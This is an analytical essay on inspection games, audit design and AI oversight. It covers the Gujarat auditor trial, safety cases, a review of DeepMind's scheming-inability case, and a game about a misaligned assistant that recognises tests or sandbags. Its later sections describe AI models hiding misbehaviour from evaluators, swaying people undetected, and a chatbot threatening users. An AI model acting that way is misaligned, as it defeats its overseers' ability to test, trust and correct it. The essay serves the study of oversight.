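One player decides whether to violate a rule while the other decides whether to inspect. In this version, the violator gains 5 points for a violation, while the inspector loses 5 points for inspecting and gains 10 for catching a violation. A violator who is caught is fined 6 points.

| | Inspector inspects | Inspector does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Other player violates | Violator −1, inspector 5 | Violator 5, inspector 0 |
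| Other player complies | Other player 0, inspector −5 | Both 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector always inspects, the other player should comply. Each inspection then wastes 5 points, so the inspector should stop, which makes violations profitable again. In the only Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, both players choose at random.

Let s be the probability of a violation and c the probability of an inspection. The inspector's average gain from inspecting is 10s − 5, and the other player's average gain from violating is 5 − 6c. A player who could gain on average from one choice would always make it, so in equilibrium both gains are zero. This gives s = 5/10 = 50% and c = 5/6 ≈ 83%.

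If the fine rises to 25, the gain from violating becomes 5 − 25c, so the inspection rate falls to 20%. The fine does not appear in the inspector's gain, so the violation rate stays at 50%. A higher fine therefore reduces inspections but not violations, as it does on average in the regulation game when regulators earn rewards for catching violators.

### Fines in the laboratory

Many field studies have failed to find that harsher punishment reduces crime. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) suggested that the inspection game could explain this and introduced an experimental design to test it. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reported two experiments with the payoffs used above.

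The 196 participants in Leipzig first took a quiz, and those who would later be able to steal earned the money at stake. They then played in groups of four, made up of two people who could steal from each other and two inspectors, one for each of them. In each theft, the thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. The groups changed every round. Everyone played 15 rounds with the low fine and 15 with the high one, and about half started with the high fine.

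Inspections fell when the fine rose, but by less than the drop from 83% to 20% that the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that thefts will stay at 50%, but the odds of a theft fell by about two-thirds.

Rauhut and Junker connect the two departures. If, for example, inspectors check 60% of the time under the low fine and 40% under the high one, a thief gains an average of 5 − 6 × 0.6 = 1.4 points under the low fine and loses an average of 5 under the high one. Thieves who respond sensibly will therefore steal less when the fine rises. Rauhut and Junker also simulated players who make random errors, and concluded that fines deter people because people are not perfectly rational. Such errors could explain the results, but so could slow learning. Fifteen rounds may be too few for inspectors to notice that they are checking too often. A much longer experiment would show whether thefts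 return to 50%.

The prediction also depends on who receives the fine. If the inspector kept the extra 19 points, catching a violation would be worth 29 points instead of 10, and the equilibrium violation rate would fall to 5/29, or 17%. *Inducing Good Behavior*, by Nosenzo and colleagues, compared fines with bonuses in inspection games, and the fines did reduce violations.

### Who pays the auditor?

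The effect of inspections is hard to measure in the field because inspectors choose which sites to visit. Hanna and Oliva (2010), in *The Impact of Inspections on Air Emissions*, found that American plants cut their emissions by 15% on average after an inspection. But if inspectors tend to visit plants when emissions are unusually high, some of that fall would have happened anyway. Assigning inspections at random removes this problem.

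*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomized trial run with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, India. The state requires its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each factory normally chooses and pays a private auditor, who should visit three times and measure its pollution. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so the researchers infer that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

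The trial ran through 2009 and 2010 and covered all 473 factories required to submit these audits in two regions. Audits continued as before at 240 factories. For the other 233, chosen at random, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery and paid them 45,000 rupees per audit from a common pool. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of these auditors' readings, usually within two weeks and without warning. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

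Near the end of the study, the colleges also rechecked some factories under the usual system, whose auditors did not expect a recheck. In the table, "just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum. The last two rows are derived from the paper's regression estimates.

| Readings | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne particles just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
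| Airborne particles just under the limit, according to rechecks | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants over the limit, according to auditors | 16% | 33% |
| All pollutants over the limit, according to rechecks | 44% | 39% |

The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, but the readings from the rechecks did not. Both would have shown the cluster if factories were cleaning up only as much as the law requires. Under the usual system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut this by about 80%.

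Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the factories in the reformed system. So the reform did not work merely by attracting more honest auditors.

These figures give an estimate of how often auditors report violations, a rate that models of auditing often assume. For every 100 readings that the rechecks found over the limit, auditors reported about 35 under the usual system and 86 under the reformed one. The earlier example of 100 AI releases assumed that an audit always revealed skipped tests. If audits revealed them only 35% of the time, the expected fine would fall from $2 million to $0.7 million, and developers would skip the tests for 79 releases instead of 40.

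About six months after the last audits, survey teams found that pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the reformed group than in the comparison group, with a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.40. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group accounted for part of this difference. It fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, although they give good reasons for thinking those readings were real.

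The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. They probably did so because only the worst polluters had much to fear from honest reports. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but this comparison was not randomized. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the effect could fade over a longer period, for instance if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with auditors. According to 3ie's *Improved Gujarat's third-party environmental audit norms*, Gujarat nevertheless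 adopted the main ideas in its audit scheme of January 2015, including random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks.

### More inspections, and a model of the regulator

Governments can also send more of their own inspectors. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four researchers, reports a trial with 960 factories in Gujarat. The regulator inspected half of them about twice as often as the rest, and the researchers required it to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

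The researchers suspected that the random visits were badly targeted, and built a formal model of the regulator to investigate. In the model, the factory and the regulator take turns after an inspection. The factory can install equipment or ignore the regulator, and the regulator can inspect again, warn the factory, punish it or leave it alone. The regulator has to document each of its actions, so the researchers could reconstruct real sequences from the files. One sequence took 13 moves over nine months, with two closure orders, before the regulator was satisfied.

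Duflo and colleagues used the trial to estimate key parameters of this model. They found that the regulator normally inspects half of the factories less than once a year, but may inspect those it expects to be dirtiest ten times. In simulations with the estimated model, inspections the regulator chose led to three times as much pollution control as the same number of random inspections.

This is much closer to a tested model than the games of AI regulation, because both the regulator's behaviour and the factories' responses come from records. The model depends on officials treating the same inspection result alike in both groups, and the officials did not know which group a report came from. In a supplement, Duflo and colleagues test this assumption on 8,897 decisions and find no significant difference between the groups. The test could have revealed if officials had gone easier on factories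 with extra inspections.

The threefold advantage is a calculation about inspections that the trial did not provide. A direct test would give the regulator extra inspections to use as it liked in some randomly chosen districts and require random visits in others. Kang and Silveira estimated a model of a regulator from records of water-pollution enforcement in California and likewise concluded that discretion helps. They calculate that removing it would raise enforcement costs and reduce compliance among the polluters whose violations do the most harm. The agreement between the two studies is useful because their data come from different countries, but neither observed a regulator losing its discretion.

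### Random safety inspections in California

Random inspections can work well on their own. California's workplace safety agency used a lottery to choose some employers in dangerous industries for inspection. In 2012 David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these employers with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces than at the others, and the cost of injuries fell 26% more. The researchers found no sign that inspections cost jobs or put firms out of business.

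The result is persuasive partly because the study measured injuries. An inspector can find more violations by looking harder, so the violation count may rise even as workplaces become safer.

The Californian and Gujarati studies both estimated the effect of random inspections, but the Californian study found a clear benefit and the Gujarati study found very little. A random visit may have worried an ordinary Californian employer more than an ordinary Gujarati factory owner, whose regulator reserved severe penalties for extreme cases. Before using either estimate, someone modelling AI inspections would need to know what happens after an inspector finds a problem.

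### Simulated firms that game their audits

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, test audit rules without real firms. In their benchmark, first released in May 2026, a simulated firm reports a figure every six months for six years. The auditor checks some of the reports against the truth and flags one if the gap is larger than

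1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the reported figure and n is the number of cases behind it. This formula allows for chance variation, which is larger in small samples.

A firm can exploit that allowance by reporting on fewer cases. Suppose the true figure is 45% and the firm reports 50%. With 1,000 cases, the auditor tolerates a gap of 3.1 percentage points and flags the report, but with 100 cases the tolerance is 9.8 points and the same exaggeration passes. Requiring at least 500 cases prevents this at the first audit, but the rule would also flag an honest firm that has only 100 cases.

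Another simulated firm exaggerates only in periods when it knows no audit is due, and the auditor never catches it. When Burnat and Davidson kept the randomly drawn audit dates secret and tried two replacement strategies, the auditor caught both in all 30 runs.

Some of these results are true by construction, since a firm that tells the truth at every audit will pass every audit. Burnat and Davidson did not fit the numbers to real companies or give the firms payoffs, and they limit their conclusions to how particular audit rules perform against particular tricks. The simulation is enough to reject a rule that an obvious trick defeats, but it cannot show how many firms would use the trick. The simulated auditor also always knows the truth and acts on it, unlike many auditors in Gujarat.

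Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, draw bolder conclusions from a game in which an AI company must remove people's data from a trained model and an auditor can only estimate whether it has done so. They report "experimental results based on real data" in which an auditor who announces the policy earns a payoff up to 2,549% higher than under the best existing method they compared it with. The real data concern how deletion affects a model's performance. The auditor and the company are still formulas, so the percentage doesn't measure how an actual auditor would fare. In their model, an auditor should inspect less as deletion requests increase. Lin and colleagues note that this fits recent cuts in audits in China, but a smaller audit budget could explain those cuts equally well.

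Lin and colleagues recommend that the auditor announce how intensively it will inspect. Burnat and Davidson show that disclosure can ruin an audit, but in their model the firm learns which reports the auditor will check. In the Gujarat trial, everyone knew that the colleges would recheck 20% of readings, but the dates were secret, so nobody knew which ones.

### From factories to AI developers

Researchers in Gujarat could randomize hundreds of factories, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI systems. If a lottery gave three of six companies independently assigned auditors, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that those three all did better than the other three even if the auditors made no difference. Researchers would learn more by randomizing within companies, for example by drawing lots for which safety claims a second auditor rechecks. But an auditor who knows that some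 claims are rechecked may become more careful with all of them. There was tentative evidence of this in Gujarat, where auditors who had recently been rechecked reported more accurately at factories under the usual system.

Defining a violation may be harder still. The legal limit for particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and two technicians with the same equipment could measure the same chimney. No instrument can measure whether a company tested a model thoroughly enough. If honest auditors often disagree about the same evidence, a second auditor's different conclusion does not show that the first report was false. Researchers would have to measure that disagreement first, by giving several auditors the same files. They could also give auditors a model with a known, deliberately hidden flaw and count how many find it.

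The audited system may also adapt. Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so a manager could run the filters properly that day. An AI model, unlike a boiler, might itself recognise a test and behave better during it. Surprise visits would not help if the questions were still recognisable as a test. Auditors could mix test cases into ordinary work, or compare the model's behaviour under test with logs of its normal use. A large difference would suggest that the audit was not measuring the model's normal behaviour, even if the company had not tried to manipulate the result.

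### The auditors due by December 31

Researchers may soon be able to collect such evidence at six companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report from December 2026.

If each AI company chooses and pays its own auditor, it will have the same arrangement that produced the false reports in Gujarat. AI auditors may still behave better, because, as Duflo and colleagues point out, auditors in a market with only a few large firms have more reputation to lose. But they add that recent American history shows this is not enough without regulatory oversight. They also suggest that assignments should last more than a year where auditors need a long time to learn a client's business, which would suit AI companies because their systems take time to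 understand.

Whether anyone learns from these audits depends on what the companies and auditors record.

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor, who pays, and what other work the auditor does for the company | Comparing auditors who have more and less to lose by reporting a failure |
| What counts as a failure, written down before the audit | Checking that auditors apply the same standard |
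| The findings before the company sees them, and the final report | Seeing whether findings soften after the company objects |
| A second auditor's findings on a random fifth of the claims | Estimating how often the first auditor passes a failure |
| Later incidents, collected by someone other than the company or its auditor | Finding out whether audits make the systems safer |

If false passes made up 29% of findings under one arrangement and about 5% under the other, as in Gujarat, rechecking only about 40 findings from each would reveal the difference four times out of five. More rechecks would be needed if mistakes cluster within companies, as they probably do.

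The most urgent record to collect is a baseline of how these six companies behave before auditors arrive, which is needed to tell whether the auditors change that behaviour. Only a few weeks remain to collect it.

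## How much evidence each use of a model requires

The six companies about to hire auditors, and the governments watching them, will make many decisions about oversight before good records exist. Some will depend partly on models that nobody has tested well. Engineers and medical regulators have long had the same problem, and their standards require more evidence when a wrong answer would do more harm.

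### Standards for medical devices and spacecraft

In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for computer models of medical devices. *In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021) explains how it works. The manufacturer first states the question the model will help to answer, such as whether an implant will crack under the heaviest load it is likely to bear. It then states the context of use, which covers what the model will calculate and what other evidence there is on the same question, such as laboratory or animal tests.

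Next, the manufacturer rates the model's risk, which combines model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the decision depends on the model compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how bad the outcome would be if the decision were wrong. The higher the risk, the more rigorous the checks have to be. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) builds on the standard in its own guidance. In the FDA's 2024 webinar on that guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, an agency scientist uses the number of test samples to illustrate levels of rigor. A manufacturer could compare the model with one physical sample, with several, or with enough for proper statistics, and a medium risk could justify using several. But Viceconti and colleagues insist that a model cannot be validated without data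 to compare it with.

*Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* (Park and Lee, 2026) applied the standard to two uses of one model, which predicts how metal plates for broken ribs bend. In the first use, the model was the only evidence that adding screw holes would not weaken a plate. In the second, it supplemented bench tests of plates with new shapes. The consequence of a mistake was the same in both uses, so the first carried more risk only because the model had more influence.

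The study also shows how much judgment the standard leaves to its users. Park and Lee rated 23 aspects of their evidence, and even for the riskier use they accepted a single test condition. The model matched bench tests to within 5% and predicted that extra holes would change performance by less than 0.2%. The prediction may be right, since any error in the model probably affects both designs alike, but they did not test a plate with extra holes.

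NASA developed its own standard partly in response to the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) also combines influence with consequence, and grades the evidence for a model from 0 to 4 on each of several factors. The table gives the levels for validation, with examples of what each might mean for a model of tired reviewers.

| Level | What NASA asks for | Example for a model of reviewers |
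|---|---|---|
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | A fatigue curve that the modeller made up |
| 1 | The concept suits the problem and compares well with whatever is available | The curve resembles published findings on fatigue |
| 2 | Key outputs match data from a sufficiently similar system | Predicted catch rates match those at another company |
| 3 | Key outputs match the real system in a representative environment | They match the company's own reviewers in a trial |
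| 4 | All outputs match the real system over its full range of operation | They match those reviewers in daily work, for every length of queue |

Turan's curve would probably score 0 for validation, because it starts far above the catch rates Anthropic reported and falls much faster than mammogram readers' catch rates do. NASA also warns against combining the scores for different factors, so a perfect score for verification cannot make up for that 0.

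At NASA's highest level of influence, the model is the only information available, with no data from the real system, a similar system or another model. Without such data, a model cannot reach even level 2 for validation. A decision-maker facing a catastrophic consequence therefore cannot get the validation the decision needs unless someone collects observations, which would both test the model and reduce its influence on the decision. NASA (2026) explains in a handbook that it relies on models more than most industries because it often builds one-of-a-kind systems that it can seldom test in operation, whereas commercial aircraft makers can fly their planes for many hours first. A company's code reviewers are much more like commercial aircraft in this respect, because the company can test them every week by planting faults in the code they review.

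### Four uses of an oversight model

How much support a claim needs depends partly on the stakes, but some claims need more than others even when the stakes are equal. Edmonds's list of modelling purposes and Parker's idea of adequacy for a purpose both suggest this. The table applies the idea to four common uses of oversight models.

| Use | Example of a claim | Least evidence needed | What would defeat the claim |
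|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrating a possibility | Sending a reviewer more actions can make a system less safe | One correct calculation in which it happens | A mistake in the calculation |
| Explaining a mechanism | Approvals rose because reviewers grew careless | A measurement of carelessness that does not come from the approvals themselves | No change in carelessness, or a rival explanation that fits as well |
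| Ranking two policies | Rule A finds more violations than rule B | The same ranking at every value of the unmeasured parameters that the evidence leaves open | A plausible value that reverses the ranking |
| Forecasting a number | 5% of faults will get past both reviewers | A held-out test in similar conditions, with the acceptable error fixed beforehand | An error larger than that, or a change in the conditions |

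No observation of real reviewers could disprove the first claim, so it cannot justify a policy by itself. The claim that the possible outcome is likely at a particular company is a different one, and it needs data from that company.

A model can rank procedures correctly despite errors that would make its forecasts unusable. If it overstates every reviewer's catch rate by a tenth, it may still identify the better of two procedures. Forecasts also take more data to check. Measuring a 5% miss rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 planted faults, whereas 200 were enough to tell independent reviewers from strongly correlated ones.

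### Two audit rules that swap places

Suppose an agency has 60 weeks of auditors' time a year to oversee 60 AI releases, half of which break a safety rule. A quick audit takes one week and finds careless violations but not concealed ones. A thorough audit takes two weeks and finds both. The agency can audit every release quickly or audit 30 randomly chosen releases thoroughly.

Let h be the share of violations that developers conceal. Quick audits find 30(1 − h) violations a year. Thorough audits find 15 on average, whatever h is.

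| Share concealed (h) | Found by 60 quick audits | Found by 30 thorough audits |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24 | 15 |
| 50% | 15 | 15 |
| 80% | 6 | 15 |

As with the correlation between two reviewers' errors, a simulation cannot reveal h, because the researcher has to type in its value first.

Suppose the agency thinks h is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. Either rule then finds 15 violations a year on average. If the agency knew h, it would choose quick audits at 20% and thorough ones at 80%, and would find 19.5 a year on average, which is 4.5 more. Further simulation has no value here, because no result would give the agency a reason to change its choice.

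The agency could measure h by spending its first year on 20 thorough audits and 20 quick ones. The thorough audits would find about ten violations, and the auditors could record which of them a quick audit would have missed. If the agency chose the value of h based on whether a quick audit would have missed most of the ten, it would choose correctly about 98% of the time. It would still find its usual 15 violations that year, but only because it initially had no reason to prefer either rule. It would have to keep measuring, since developers who learn that audits are quick may start to conceal more.

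### Safety cases

Companies and regulators rarely base decisions on one model. They need an argument that combines all the evidence, and many now favour safety cases, like the one that Buhl and colleagues sketched for debate. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry was the first to adopt safety cases formally, in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include them in their safety policies.

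In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that to cause such harm, a scheming model would need basic awareness of its own situation and would have to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans. It then used tests to argue that Gemini lacked these abilities.

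DeepMind justified the demanding standard for stealth by reasoning that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need comparable skill. If the AI system's oversight is weaker, a much less skilled model could do severe harm, and the tests would have been designed to detect too high a level of ability.

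*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found this claim "asserted, not demonstrated". DeepMind's diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" in support, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning in DeepMind's paper. It did not specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can step in, or which tasks the model may do. The reviewers also noted that in DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being detected.

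The reviewers also offer counterexamples to the general claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In 2012 a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Neither required stealth. The Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike case is enough to refute the general claim. Both cases were accidents at other companies, so they don't show whether DeepMind's own oversight would stop a saboteur. For that, the reviewers rightly ask for records of how well DeepMind's reviewers and monitors perform against realistic attempts to get past them.

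The tests of Gemini also provided less evidence than a reader might expect from their number. Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish a task. Barrett and colleagues reasoned in terms of likelihood ratios and judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked the behaviours tested, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in real use. They gave no numbers because they thought any would be too subjective.

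For systems that can cause severe harm, engineers typically want a failure probability of around one in a billion. Testing alone could hardly establish a rate that low. If a system passes n representative tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence, so demonstrating a rate of one in a billion would take about 3 billion tests without a failure.

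The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it as exploratory research. They judged it by the standard for deployment, which is strict if the case was only research. They also praised it as unusually explicit. DeepMind had listed many of the weaknesses, and it may hold evidence that it didn't publish.

Feakins and colleagues criticize a published AI safety case that claims a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. The claim rests directly on test results, with no argument for why those results support it. They also object that most AI safety cases focus on the moment of deployment. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not just because it passed its tests. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a document that only confirms a decision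 already made.

They rightly point out that researchers recommend safety cases for AI because safety cases have worked in industries such as nuclear power, and that this record no longer supports the AI versions if they leave out the methods those industries used. The comparison with aircraft engines is limited, though, because engineers know why an engine's parts work, whereas the developers of a large AI model cannot explain most of what training has produced. The history of a model's development may therefore reassure people less than an engine's does.

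### When the tested system may be strategic

DeepMind and its reviewers both mention sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple game to work out how much evaluators can learn from a test when the tested system may recognise the test and change its behaviour.

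A company tests a coding assistant 1,000 times and, if it never misbehaves, uses it 10,000 times. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it would prefer to write insecure code once it is in use. An aligned assistant always passes. The table covers three assumptions about a misaligned assistant. The probabilities in the third column follow from Bayes's theorem.

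| Assumption about a misaligned assistant | Chance that it passes all tests | Chance that an assistant that passed is misaligned | Insecure programs if a misaligned one passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| It misbehaves 1% of the time, whatever the situation | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| It cannot tell tests from real use, and chooses the best rate for its aims | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| It always recognises a test | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |

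The company sees the same 1,000 clean results in every row. They are overwhelming evidence of safety in the first row but no evidence in the last, because both kinds of assistant were certain to pass there.

In the second row, a misaligned assistant responds to more tests by misbehaving less often. Its chance of passing therefore stays near 37% however many tests there are, although it does less damage afterwards. Kovařík and colleagues also consider an assistant that sometimes sees an unmistakable sign that it is in real use. If such signs are common enough, its best plan may be to behave perfectly until it sees one, in which case extra tests make no difference. The value of further testing thus depends on how often such signs appear in real use, which has to be measured, like the share of concealed violations in the audit example.

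Kovařík and colleagues describe their models as basic illustrations and warn against treating results about a model as results about reality. Their game shows that a thousand clean tests can be worthless, but not that this is true of any existing system. Researchers can look for evidence of that by asking AI models to tell test transcripts from real ones, but a low score would be hard to interpret, since a strategic AI might hide this ability too.

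### The case against waiting for evidence

This section could be read as advice to do nothing until the data arrive, which Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue can be dangerous in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. Some harms leave no record until it is too late to prevent them. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before the launch that destroyed it. The existing evidence is also biased, because researchers study what is easy to measure and companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation for years.

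The objection is strongest where the risky activity is allowed by default. When a device maker's model fails the FDA's standard, the device has to wait, which protects the public. If a legislature applies an equally strict standard to models of AI risk, the regulation has to wait, and the public is exposed to the risk while the AI system is on sale.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. Limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but it is a poor reason to postpone rules that would improve understanding. They list 15 such rules, including registering advanced models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and commissioning independent risk assessments. They answer complaints about the burden of these rules by arguing that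 it is usually much lighter than that of substantive regulation and that large developers have already promised to do some of these things.

This argument is persuasive for process rules, and models of oversight would benefit from the data. But it gives no support to a badly tested model. A government may be right to act on weak evidence, but it should know the evidence is weak so that it chooses measures it can reverse. The distinction also leaves open what to do when a substantive decision cannot wait.

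### Choosing without knowing which model is right

Deep uncertainty exists when people do not know, or cannot agree on, which model is right or how probable the different outcomes are. One approach, which researchers at the RAND Corporation helped develop, is to test each policy in many models and look for one that does tolerably in all of them, rather than the one that does best in a single model.

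The agency with two kinds of audit could do this if it had to choose a rule before measuring h. A third option is to split its time equally between the two kinds, which allows 30 quick audits and 15 thorough ones.

| Rule | Found if 20% are concealed | Found if 80% are concealed | Largest shortfall from the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All quick | 24 | 6 | 9 |
| All thorough | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Half and half | 19.5 | 10.5 | 4.5 |

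The mixed rule is not the best rule at either value, but it is at most 4.5 violations worse than the best one. The agency can see this without deciding how probable each value is, so the approach answers the objection that careful modellers can only recommend delay.

Choosing a policy that performs tolerably across several models still requires someone to decide what "tolerably" means and which models to include. An agency that wants the smallest shortfall will split its time, while one that wants the best guaranteed result will choose thorough audits, which find 15 in either case. If the rule looks only at the worst case, whoever adds the most pessimistic model has great influence over the choice. Analysts therefore still have to compare each model's assumptions with what people know, as Pfleiderer recommends.

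The range of models may also omit the correct one. Both tables assume that a thorough audit finds every violation. If developers or the AI systems themselves could also hide violations from thorough audits, then with 80% of violations concealed, the thorough rule would find 3 and the quick rule would find 6. The thorough rule, which had looked safest, would be the worst of the three options, and no comparison among the original models would have revealed this.

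Many of these methods also rely on changing the policy as evidence comes in, which works only if the policy produces that evidence. Under the all-quick rule, a rise in concealment from 20% to 80% would cut the violations found from 24 a year to 6, and the agency might well conclude that developers had become more honest. The mixed rule includes 15 thorough audits a year, which would show how many violations the quick audits were missing.
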